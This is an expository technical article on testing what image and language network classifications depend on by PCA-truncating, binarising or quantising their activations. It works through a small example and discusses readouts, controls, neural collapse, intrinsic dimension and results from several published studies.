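# Testing what a neural network's classifications depend on by truncating or coarsening its activations

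## What does it mean to test a network by damaging its activations?

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a label, such as "cat". It does this through a series of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The numbers that reach a later layer are its only information about the input. Truncation and coarsening tests are used to find out what in those numbers the label depends on. An experimenter discards part of the information in them, for example by keeping only their signs or rounding them to a few levels, and counts how many inputs the network still labels correctly.

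Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) ran an early test of this kind in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They set every positive activation in a layer of an image network to 1 and all the others to 0, then trained a simple classifier on the result. Engineers use nearly the same operations to make networks run with less memory and computation. For example, storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory they take up by a factor of four (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021, *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*). Several of the formulas below come from that work.

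### A small classifier

Picture a network that sorts small photographs into three classes: cat, dog and truck. The image enters as a vector of pixel values, h⁽⁰⁾, and layer number l then computes

z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾, followed by h⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(z⁽ˡ⁾).

Training sets the matrix of weights W and the vector of biases b. The function φ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. Each entry of h is the output of one unit (or neuron) for this image, called the unit's *activation*. The activation vectors that a set of images produces at one layer make up the layer's *representation*.

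One more matrix follows the last of these layers and gives each class a score, called its *logit*. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A *margin* is the difference between the logits of two classes.

Suppose the last layer before the logits has four units (real ones often have hundreds) and uses tanh as φ, and a photograph of a cat produces h = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.5). Let the weights be (1, −1, −1, −1) for cat, (1, 1, 1, 0) for dog and (−1, 0, 1, 1) for truck, with no biases. The logits are then 1.2 for cat, 1.1 for dog and −1.0 for truck, so the network classifies the photograph as a cat by a margin of only 0.1.

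The margin determines how much damage the answer can take. If the damage turns h into ĥ, the lead of cat over dog shrinks by (w_cat − w_dog) · (h − ĥ). Here w_cat − w_dog is (0, −2, −2, −1), so changing the first entry doesn't affect the lead, while changing the second or third shifts it by twice the size of the change. This formula only works in the last layer. Damage further back passes through nonlinear layers, so the experimenter has to run the network to see the effect.

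### Three kinds of damage

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes it as a search: take the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and carry on until there are as many directions as units. Linear algebra gives them all at once. Following the recipe in Sihag, Cavallo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Covariance Matrices*, one collects the activation vectors h₁, …, hₙ for n images, subtracts their mean μ, and forms the covariance matrix

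C = 1/(n − 1) · Σⱼ (hⱼ − μ)(hⱼ − μ)ᵀ.

Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are the principal components (PCs). The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the activations along uᵢ, and the components run from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. *PCA truncation* keeps the top k:

ĥ = μ + Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ [uᵢ · (h − μ)] uᵢ.

The *explained variance* is the sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them.

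For the small classifier, suppose the mean μ is (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1) and the four components are ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1), with eigenvalues 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The first two components then explain 80% of the variance. The cat vector minus the mean is (0.8, −0.2, 0.4, −0.4), and its coordinates along the components are 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The components are ordered by variance over the whole set, so a single image can have a larger second coordinate than first, as this one does. Keeping the first two coordinates and adding the mean back gives (0.7, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4). The later weights were trained on vectors scattered around μ, so leaving the mean out would damage the activations in a second way, beyond the truncation being tested.

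*Binarisation* starts from a different way of taking the vector apart. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, write each activation as hⱼ = Sⱼ · Mⱼ, where the sign Sⱼ is +1 if the activation is above zero and −1 otherwise, and the magnitude Mⱼ is its absolute size. Binarisation keeps S and throws M away. That leaves open which two numbers to put in. Agrawal and colleagues used 1 and 0. If the network's own later layers are to receive the result, plain ±1 may be far too large or too small for them, so it makes sense to multiply the sign vector by some α. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, work out the best α for a vector of weights, and the algebra is the same for activations. With m units, the squared error is

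‖h − αS‖² = α²m − 2α Σⱼ |hⱼ| + ‖h‖²,

and setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = (1/m) Σⱼ |hⱼ|, the mean absolute value. For the cat vector that is 2.0/4 = 0.5, and the binarised vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

Göring and colleagues use a finer replacement. They replace each unit's magnitude with that unit's average over many images, using one average for when its sign is positive and another for when it is negative. For a ReLU layer this is clearly better, because a unit at zero stays at zero, whereas ±α would move it to −α. The replacement also splits every margin exactly into a part that depends only on the signs and a remainder. The signs-only answer can differ from the full answer only if, for some pair of classes, the remainder is at least as large as the signs-only margin.

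*Quantisation* rounds each activation to one of a small number of levels. With b bits there are 2ᵇ of them, spaced a step s apart. In the version that Nagel and colleagues give for numbers of either sign,

ĥⱼ = s · clamp(round(hⱼ/s); −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1),

where "clamp" pulls anything beyond the two limits back to the nearer one. ReLU outputs are never negative, so for them the grid can run from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1 instead. Rounding costs at most s/2 per entry and clamping can cost more, a trade-off that becomes serious in large networks with a few outsized activations. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) uses a rule for the step that avoids clamping altogether: divide the largest absolute value by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. With three bits the cat vector gets a step of 0.9/3 = 0.3 and becomes (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.6).

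With two bits, the step is 0.9 and the result is (0.9, 0, 0, −0.9). The two smaller entries become zero and lose their signs. Binarisation is therefore not simply the coarsest setting of this rounding rule, because two-bit rounding can lose signs that binarisation keeps, and the rule divides by zero at one bit.

| Version of the vector | Entries | Squared error | Cat logit | Dog logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
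| Undamaged | (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.5) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | cat |
| Top 2 PCs | (0.7, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4) | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | dog |
| Rescaled signs | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.5 | cat |
| 3 bits | (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.6) | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.9 | cat |
| 2 bits | (0.9, 0, 0, −0.9) | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.9 | cat |

Truncation changed the vector less than binarisation did, but only truncation changed the answer, because it happened to remove the part of the vector where cat and dog differ. These weights are made up to show the effect, and a real test counts answers over thousands of images. But in real networks too, the size of the change to the vector is a poor guide to how much the classification suffers.

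### Two readouts

The table feeds each damaged vector to the network's own final weights. This is the *original readout*: the later layers stay as they are and receive ĥ in place of h. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, worked this way with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They projected a layer's output onto k chosen directions and let the rest of the network run with no retraining. (Their directions come from comparing two trained networks, in a procedure that begins with a close relative of PCA.)

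The alternative is a *new readout*, a classifier trained from scratch on the damaged activations. Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear one. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) truncated the activations of a CIFAR-10 network and trained three different classifiers on the result. In one of their tests, Göring and colleagues found the training images whose activation signs differed from the test image's in the fewest places and took the most common label among them, which involves no training in the usual sense.

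Testing damaged activations with the original readout shows whether the network still works, while fitting a new readout shows whether the information is still there. A network can stop working even when no information is lost. For example, multiplying every activation in the small classifier by −1 changes the cat's logits to −1.2, −1.1 and 1.0, so the network answers "truck". A new linear classifier would still recover every answer by reversing the signs of the weights. The choice between 1/0 and ±1 in binarisation is a less artificial example. A new linear readout can absorb the difference into its weights and bias, but the original readout receives different inputs under the two codes and may well produce different answers.

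A new readout also has a weakness, because its score depends on which classifier the researcher picks. In the earlier part of Harley and colleagues' network, the scores of their three classifiers followed differently shaped curves as the number of components grew. It is easier to see what each kind of readout lets a researcher conclude by comparing it with ordinary probing, where a researcher trains a small classifier on undamaged activations to see whether some property can be read from them.

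Survival can also be measured in two ways, by comparing accuracy against the true labels before and after the damage, or by counting how often the damaged network gives the same answer as the undamaged one. Göring and colleagues report both. The second is stricter, because two classifiers that are each right on 92% of images could still disagree on 16% of them if their mistakes never overlap.

### Why the choice of axes matters

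Signs and rounded values are properties of individual units, while principal components are directions that depend only on the shape of the whole cloud of activation vectors. We can rotate the activation space without changing the logits by multiplying every activation vector by a rotation matrix Q and the next layer's weights by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation.

Replacing h with Qh and adjusting the weights to match does not change the logits after PCA truncation. The covariance matrix becomes QCQᵀ, the components become Quᵢ, and the eigenvalues stay the same. The truncated vector is therefore Qĥ, which the adjusted weights turn into exactly the logits that ĥ gave. Keeping only the signs of the activations can give different logits, because the signs of Qh are in general not Q times the signs of h.

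If we rotate the axes to lie along the four principal components, the same cat vector has entries (0.3, 1.0, 0.4, 0.1). All four are positive, with a mean of 0.45, so binarisation replaces each with 0.45. In the original axes, the result is (0.9, 0, 0, 0), which keeps the first entry but loses the other three, so cat and dog tie at 0.9. With three-bit rounding, dog wins by about 0.17 in the rotated axes, whereas cat won by 0.6 in the original axes. Rotating the axes changes neither the image nor the function that the network computes.

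Truncation tests whether the answer depends on the directions in which the activations vary little, while binarisation and quantisation test whether it depends on exact values along one particular set of axes. However, the version of PCA that Harley and colleagues used also depends on the axes, because they first divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation, which is a common step.

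Whether a real network can be rotated like this depends on where the rotation is applied. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, point out that in a purely linear network the next layer can always undo a rotation. It generally cannot if the rotation comes before a φ that acts on each entry separately. They tested this on an image network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by rotating a layer at random before φ, freezing it, retraining everything after it, and then doing the same to the next layer. Retraining did not repair the damage, and error rose about as much as when layers were frozen with random weights. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives the same explanation in general terms, that a function acting on each entry separately singles out the unit axes, usually called a privileged basis, and breaks the symmetry of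 the space. A test of signs in these layers therefore examines something the network's own computation uses.

This argument fails for the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The residual stream is a running vector to which every layer adds its output. *ARO* (2026) shows that one can rotate the entire stream without changing what the model computes, as long as one applies the same rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The proof relies on RMSNorm, a normalisation step that a rotation does not disturb. Two transformers could therefore give the same output for every input and still get different scores on a sign test of the residual stream.

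In trained models the axes are less arbitrary than that suggests. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 language models. For each unit of one model, they found the single unit in another model that correlated best with it, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, a small gap that had the same direction in all 12 pairs. The original axes also matched less well than the best rotation they found, which is why they call the axes "partially canonical". A sign test on a residual stream therefore probably measures something real, but it would be rash to treat the result as a fact about the model's function alone.

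### The minimum controls

Enough damage will ruin any network, so a drop in accuracy has to be compared with something, most importantly the effect of random damage of the same extent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports experiments that removed the directions carrying a grammatical property in BERT, a language model, to see whether word prediction suffered. One widely used method removed 779 directions to erase each word's grammatical role, and accuracy fell from 94% to 9%. Removing 779 random directions lowered it to 5%, so the first drop is not good evidence that BERT relies on grammatical roles. Another method needed to remove only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79%, compared with 94% after removing 41 random directions, which gives some support to the claim that BERT relies on grammatical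 roles.

The matching control for a truncation test is to keep k random directions, or k random units, instead of the top k components. Raghu and colleagues compared their directions with both random units and the most active units. On average, k random directions out of m keep a share k/m of the variance, so the random-direction control matches the number of dimensions but not the variance. Binarisation and rounding don't remove a countable number of directions, so the nearest equivalent control for them is random noise with the same squared error.

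Accuracy on damaged and intact activations has to be measured with the same kind of readout. If a new linear classifier scores 70% on binarised activations, the right comparison is the score of a linear classifier trained on the intact activations, not the full network's accuracy.

The other end of the scale is chance accuracy, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. When the classes are unequal, it is the share of the most common class, and comparing with even guessing instead can be badly misleading. After one removal in the BERT study, a classifier could still name a word's part of speech, out of 12, for 34% of words. That is only two percentage points above chance, because 32% of the words belonged to a single class. Guessing evenly among the 12 would give about 8%, and comparing with that figure would suggest that much more information had survived.

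Finally, the components must come from data other than the test images. If they are fitted on 100 test images, 99 components will reproduce all 100 activation vectors exactly, however wide the layer is. Harley and colleagues avoided this by computing the scaling and the components on the training images and applying both unchanged to the test images. Any typical magnitudes or step sizes estimated from images must also come from data other than the test images.

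Separate data also show how stable the components are. Sihag and colleagues bound the probability that an estimated component overlaps noticeably with the wrong true one. The bound scales as 1/(n(λᵢ − λⱼ)²), where n is the number of samples, so halving the gap between two eigenvalues means four times as much data is needed for the same bound. If the cut at k falls between two nearly equal eigenvalues, which of the two components is kept is close to random, and a new sample of images may reverse the choice.

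## How many principal components does an image classifier need?

An image classifier often needs very few principal components on CIFAR-10. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and tested a fully connected layer of 512 units near its output. With the original readout, 25 directions in that layer gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. The number needed varies a great deal with the layer, the number of classes and the readout.

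### Directions that two networks share

Raghu and colleagues chose the 25 directions by how well two networks agreed on them, rather than taking the top principal components. They trained the same kind of network twice, from different random starting weights, and ran the same images through both. They used variance only for a first cut, keeping enough high-variance directions in each network to cover 99% of the variance. They then applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds one direction in each network such that the two sets of coordinates, image by image, correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They kept the directions with the highest correlations.

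The two controls, keeping random units and keeping the most active units, took far more than 25 units to reach the same accuracy. One reason is that the shared directions are spread over many units. When the experimenters projected a layer onto its top 20 directions and then kept only the 100 units that mattered most to those directions, accuracy fell, so each direction involves at least five units on average.

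In one case, Raghu and colleagues cut each of several successive top layers to 35% of its size, and performance hardly changed, even though the damage from truncating several layers at once could have added up.

We can't tell from these results whether agreement between networks was needed, or whether the top components of a single network would have done as well. Yadav (2026) tested a single network in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. It was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network whose blocks each add their output to their input, with 86.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yadav truncated the 512 activations just before the logits and kept the original readout.

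| Variance to be kept | Components needed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 48 | −0.03 |
| 95% | 16 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 8 | −3.02 |
| 70% | 7 | −5.18 |

Going from 512 components to nine barely lowers accuracy, but removing one more lowers it by three points. Two other networks gave similar results at the 95% level. A ResNet-34 lost 0.06 points with 14 components, and a DenseNet-121 gained 0.02 with 15.

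### Why ten classes need nine components

Part of the explanation is algebra. As in the small classifier, the activation vector h affects the margin between classes a and b only through (w_a − w_b) · h. With ten classes, every difference w_a − w_b is a combination of the nine vectors w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, …, w₁₀ − w₁. Any part of h at right angles to those nine has no effect on the answer. This is true of every linear readout with ten classes, even an untrained one. However, it doesn't explain why the readout uses the nine directions with the most variance.

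In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. Across three types of network and seven image datasets, the last layer settled into the same pattern, which they called *neural collapse*. The activation vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and form equal angles with one another. The readout's weight vectors line up with the class means, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activation vector.

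Suppose the shrinking is complete, so that every image of class c produces exactly the vector μ_c. If the C classes are equally large, the overall mean is μ_G = (1/C) Σ μ_c, and therefore

Σ_c (μ_c − μ_G) = 0.

Each centred class mean is then minus the sum of the others, so the C of them span at most C − 1 dimensions. (If the classes differ in size, the same holds with each term weighted by the size of its class.) Since no variation remains within the classes, the covariance matrix is

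(1/C) Σ_c (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ,

apart from a constant factor close to 1. It has at most C − 1 eigenvalues above zero, so truncating to C − 1 components returns every vector unchanged. In geometric terms, two points lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and ten fit into nine dimensions.

Because the class means have equal lengths and angles, the C − 1 components should also have equal variance. With ten classes, each should hold one ninth of the total, or 11%. Yadav's figures are close to this. Seven components hold just over 70% of the variance, eight hold just over 80% and nine hold just over 90%, so each holds about a tenth. The collapse is incomplete, because the other 503 components still hold up to a tenth of the variance between them. But if the readout's weights line up with the class means, as they do under neural collapse, this remaining variation is at right angles to the directions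 the readout uses.

With fewer than nine components, accuracy depends on which direction is removed. In the ideal case, removing the direction that joins two class means makes those two classes identical. The classifier then mislabels half of their images, and accuracy falls by ten points. Removing a direction that separates five of the classes from the other five leaves every answer correct, because the remaining eight dimensions still keep each class closest to its own weights. Nearly equal eigenvalues make the order of the components close to random, so Yadav's drop of 3.02 points is one of a wide range of values that different training runs could give.

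The experiment supports the claim that this network's final weights hardly use most dimensions on CIFAR-10 images, which is narrower than Yadav's conclusion that those dimensions are uninformative noise. The argument from neural collapse is also weaker when there are many classes. The ImageNet photograph dataset has 1,000 classes, so C − 1 is 999, more than the 512 units in a ResNet-18's last layer.

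### Earlier layers and new readouts

Harley and colleagues measured how many components were needed at different depths of a ResNet-18 with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They truncated the activations after the initial pooling layer and after each of the eight blocks, keeping from one component to all of them. Their three new readouts were a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the ten closest training images, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean, and a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates the classes with boundaries that leave as wide a gap as possible, while tolerating some errors.

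In layers up to block 4, nearest neighbours improved up to about 100 components and then became clearly worse, the nearest-mean classifier levelled off at about the same point, and the SVM kept improving up to the full layer. On the untruncated activations, the SVM was the best of the three or tied for best at every depth.

Choosing the nearest mean gives linear boundaries, because ‖h‖² appears in the squared distance to every mean and cancels when two distances are compared, although Harley and colleagues describe the SVM as the only linear method of the three. The curves more likely differ because the methods weight the components differently. Adding component i changes the comparison between two class means by an amount on the order of its variance λᵢ, so components with little variance barely affect the nearest-mean classifier, however well they separate the classes. An SVM can give such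 a component a large weight. The SVM's continued improvement is evidence that low-variance components carry information about the class.

From block 5 onwards, the differences between the three readouts disappeared. Their accuracy rose steeply between one and ten components, then levelled off at the network's own accuracy. To compare layers, Harley and colleagues counted the components each readout needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy at that layer. In blocks 6 to 8, each readout needed two or three. In the later half of the network, the components needed held only 20% to 40% of the variance.

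These numbers are less surprising than they look. A truncation counts as a failure only if accuracy falls below 90% of the original 92.5%, or about 83%. The error rate can therefore more than double, from 7.5% to about 17%, before that happens. If nine components share the variance equally, two hold 22% and three hold 33%, which is within the reported range.

Results of two or three components are also consistent with Yadav's nine, because the readouts differ. If each class has shrunk almost to a point, ten classes projected onto a plane are still ten separate points unless two happen to coincide, and a new readout can draw boundaries around them. With the original weights, which stay fixed, a class whose projected mean lies near the centre gets a low logit even for its own images, and a class further out in the same direction can get a higher one.

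Harley and colleagues suggest that the network is already fully collapsed at block 5. The three readouts agree, which is indirect evidence for this, since all of them could easily tell classes apart if the classes formed tight, well-separated clusters. A direct test would compare the variance within classes to the variance between them at each layer. The results also come from a single trained network.

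### Counting dimensions on a curved surface

Principal components count flat dimensions, and a set of vectors can have few degrees of freedom and still need many components. Take the points

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos mt, sin mt),

where t runs evenly from 0 to 2π. They lie on a closed curve, so a single number, t, identifies each point. Yet the 2m coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so keeping all the variance takes 2m components. The smallest number of coordinates that can describe the points, here one, is called their *intrinsic dimension*.

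Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions the volume around a point grows as the d-th power of the distance, and it follows that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. Given N points, the most likely value of d is

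d = N / Σᵢ ln(r₂/r₁)ᵢ.

On a curve, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 18 dimensions it is typically only 4% further.

In VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, TwoNN estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer's activations at about 18, but capturing 90% of their variance took about 200 principal components. Ansuini and colleagues also applied TwoNN to random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the activations. The estimate for these vectors was about a hundred times larger, so the low estimate for the real activations comes from structure that the covariance matrix doesn't capture.

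Across 14 networks, the estimate rose in the early layers, often to between 100 and 120, and then fell towards the output. In the last hidden layer it ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower values made fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94). The number of components needed for 90% of the variance changed across the layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, so it is a poor measure of what training has done. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in recordings from four successive visual areas of the rat brain.

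The rise, at least, can't be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note that the usual layers are Lipschitz functions, which stretch any distance by at most a fixed factor L: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. They prove that such functions can't increase the dimension. A Lipschitz function can collapse a curve to a point, for example, but it can't spread the curve out into a surface. So if the estimates rise from one layer to the next, they don't track the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high. Ansuini and colleagues had already advised treating values above about 20 as lower bounds.

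The theorem applies as distances shrink to zero, while TwoNN uses the distances in a sample of a few thousand images. The estimates may therefore still describe how images are spaced at that scale, and they are still linked to test accuracy. But an experimenter can't use them to decide how many components to keep. Under complete neural collapse, for example, ten isolated points have an intrinsic dimension of zero but need nine components.

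Harley and colleagues show that two readouts gain nothing from more than 100 components. They infer that the curved surface containing the activations probably lies in a space of about 100 dimensions. This goes too far, because the activations themselves may vary in many more directions.

### Random units often do almost as well

If a few components are enough, it is tempting to think that PCA has found something special. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tried keeping units picked at random. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the units in the layer before the logits, and trained a new linear readout for a different dataset. Their measure of *diffused redundancy* is

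DR = 1 − f/m,

where m is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of random units that reaches a chosen fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy, averaged over several random picks. A score of 0.90 means that a random tenth of the units is enough. With δ = 0.9, the scores were as follows (Flowers has 102 classes of flower, and Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog).

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
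|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

About 205 random units from the ResNet-50 layer are enough for CIFAR-10, but Flowers needs about 1,640 from the same layer. Redundancy therefore depends on both the layer and the task. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain the difference. It can't be the only cause, since CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, almost as many as Flowers, and the ResNet-50's redundancy score on it is 0.50.

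Width explains much of the difference between networks. In units, the values in the CIFAR-10 column are between about 100 and 205 for every network, although the layers range from 384 to 4,096 units. These figures are rough because the experimenters tried only a limited number of subset sizes. They also trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower last layers and found less redundancy. When the last layer had only eight units, a readout needed more than 90% of the layer to come close to full performance.

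Small random subsets of units did worse than the same number of top components, but subsets larger than about 20% of the layer did almost as well. Random units also clearly beat random projections, in which each new coordinate mixes all the units with random weights. In a truncation test, random projections are therefore an easier control to beat than random units.

In the experiment by Raghu and colleagues, random units did much worse than chosen directions. That experiment kept the original readout after removing units, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained a new one for each subset. The datasets and networks also differed, but the readout probably explains much of the difference in results.

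Average accuracy can also hide large losses in some classes. When Nanda and colleagues dropped units, a few classes lost much of their accuracy while others lost little. A layer that keeps 90% of its average accuracy may have become nearly useless for one class, so per-class accuracy is worth reporting alongside the average.

### Letting the network adapt

A new readout adapts only the last step. Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, let the whole network adapt, by truncating it early in training and then training it further. If U is the matrix whose columns are the top k components of a layer's input, they replace the input h, weights W and bias b by

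h̃ = Uᵀ(h − μ), W̃ = WU, b̃ = b + Wμ.

When the change is made, W̃h̃ + b̃ equals Wĥ + b, where ĥ is the truncated vector, so the change is ordinary PCA truncation written with a smaller weight matrix. Training then continues with U fixed.

They chose this approach after watching the components develop in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. One of its layers received 8,192 activations. After two passes through the training data, only about 50 components had a variance above 0.1, and the network had already reached 70% accuracy. By the fifth pass, accuracy had risen to its peak of 75%, and the number of components above that threshold had grown to about 200.

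The truncated version of this network had 102,000 trainable weights instead of 2.4 million, and it was 77.25% accurate, compared with 75.16% for the original. The gain disappeared when the experimenters left one large layer untruncated, which suggests truncation helped by preventing overfitting. On ImageNet, a truncated VGG-19 had 27 million trainable weights instead of 144 million and lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. A wide ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with 62 million trainable weights instead of 98 million.

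These results show that a narrower network can learn the task. They are weaker evidence about what the original network depends on, because further training can move information from the discarded directions into the ones that remain.

### Vision transformers

Recent work has moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes words. In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) truncated the final activations of four such networks and trained new linear readouts on a tenth of ImageNet's training images. For ViT-B, using PCA to reduce the activations from 768 dimensions to 384 lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 68.4%, and reducing them to 192 lowered it to 65.8%. The larger ViT-L had an accuracy of 79.6% with all 1,024 dimensions,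 79.4% with 384 and 78.1% with 192.

These networks needed hundreds of components, while nine had been enough on CIFAR-10. The difference probably has more to do with the number of classes than the type of network, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

Lewis and colleagues also revived the idea behind SVCCA and chose directions by agreement between two networks. With 384 dimensions, ViT-B then reached 73.1%, well above both PCA and the full set of activations. They take this as evidence that agreement between networks is a better guide than variance, but another of their results casts doubt on that explanation. When they paired ViT-B with the larger ViT-L, CCA kept all 768 dimensions and accuracy still rose from 68.6% to 74.7%. Unless some direction has no variance, that transformation is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information, and any linear readout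 of the new activations has an exact equivalent on the old ones.

This is probably because their CCA procedure also rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, which makes a linear readout easier to train in a fixed number of steps. A fair comparison would rescale the principal components in the same way. CCA also failed badly on Caltech-101, a dataset with classes of very unequal size. A ViT-B scored 86.3% there with its original activations, 91.6% with PCA and 55.2% with CCA.

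Other studies of vision transformers count the components needed for a given share of the variance, and their results don't follow a single pattern. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) covers attention heads, which move information between patches. The number of components needed for 99% of a head's variance grew steadily with depth, while the first component's share of the variance fell from about 50% to 10%. TwoNN estimates did not grow in the same way, which suggests that the later representations are more curved. In *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025), the number of components needed for 95% of the variance peaked in the middle layers of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and a linear readout also classified best from those layers.

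Counting the dimensions needed to tell classes apart can give the opposite trend. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) reports that the number of dimensions needed to keep classes linearly separable falls from layer to layer in large models that handle both images and text. These results don't conflict, because the models and tasks differ, but they show that a count based on variance isn't a substitute for one based on accuracy.

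In *RePack then Refine* (2025), about 32 components held 77% of the variance in the patch activations of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and the paper describes the remaining 700 or more dimensions as dominated by redundancy. The variance figures can't establish this, because they don't measure whether any task depends on those dimensions. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025) did test a task, using activations from DINOv3 models to sort photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches into seven kinds of object. A classifier built on eight components beat one trained on all the activations, but only with a correction for the bias from discarding the rest.

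## Why can a component with little variance decide the answer?

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the components with the most variance were also the ones that separated the classes. PCA does not guarantee this, because it uses neither the labels nor the network's later weights. A component can have the most variance because of something that does not affect the answer, such as the brightness of a photograph.

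### A direction with 1% of the variance

Suppose a layer's activations vary along only two perpendicular directions. Along the first, they follow a property unrelated to the class, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Along the second, one class has a mean of +1 and the other a mean of −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the classes are equally large, the variance along the second direction is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, where 1² comes from the distance between the class means and 0.2² from the spread within each class.

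The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so these directions are the principal components, and the first holds 100/101.04, or 99.0%, of the variance. Keeping only that component removes all information about the class, so any readout, original or new, will be right half the time. The other component holds only 1.0% of the variance, but keeping it alone and drawing the boundary at zero gives an almost perfect classifier. It makes a mistake only when an activation lies more than five standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, which happens about three times in ten million for normally distributed activations.

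Accuracy in this example depends on the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes, and explained variance does not measure that ratio. Making the nuisance activations ten times larger would cut the class direction's share of the variance to 0.01% without changing any answers.

Dividing each unit by its standard deviation first, as Harley and colleagues did, doesn't always solve the problem. It works if one unit carries the nuisance n and another carries the class signal c. But if the two units carry (n + c)/√2 and (n − c)/√2, they have the same variance, so the division rescales both equally and the nuisance still accounts for 99% of the total variance.

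### Variance times sensitivity

The effect of removing a component depends on its variance and on how strongly the later computation responds to it. Let f be a logit, let aⱼ = uⱼ · (h − μ) be an activation vector's coordinate along component j, and let gⱼ be the slope of f along uⱼ, meaning how much the logit rises per unit of movement in that direction. Removing component j moves the vector by −aⱼuⱼ, which changes the logit by about −aⱼgⱼ. The average of aⱼ² over many inputs is the variance λⱼ, so

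average of (change in f)² ≈ λⱼ gⱼ².

For a linear readout, the slope is the same for every input and the formula is exact. In earlier layers, the slope differs between inputs, and removing a large component can move the vector to a point where the slope is different, so the formula is only a first approximation.

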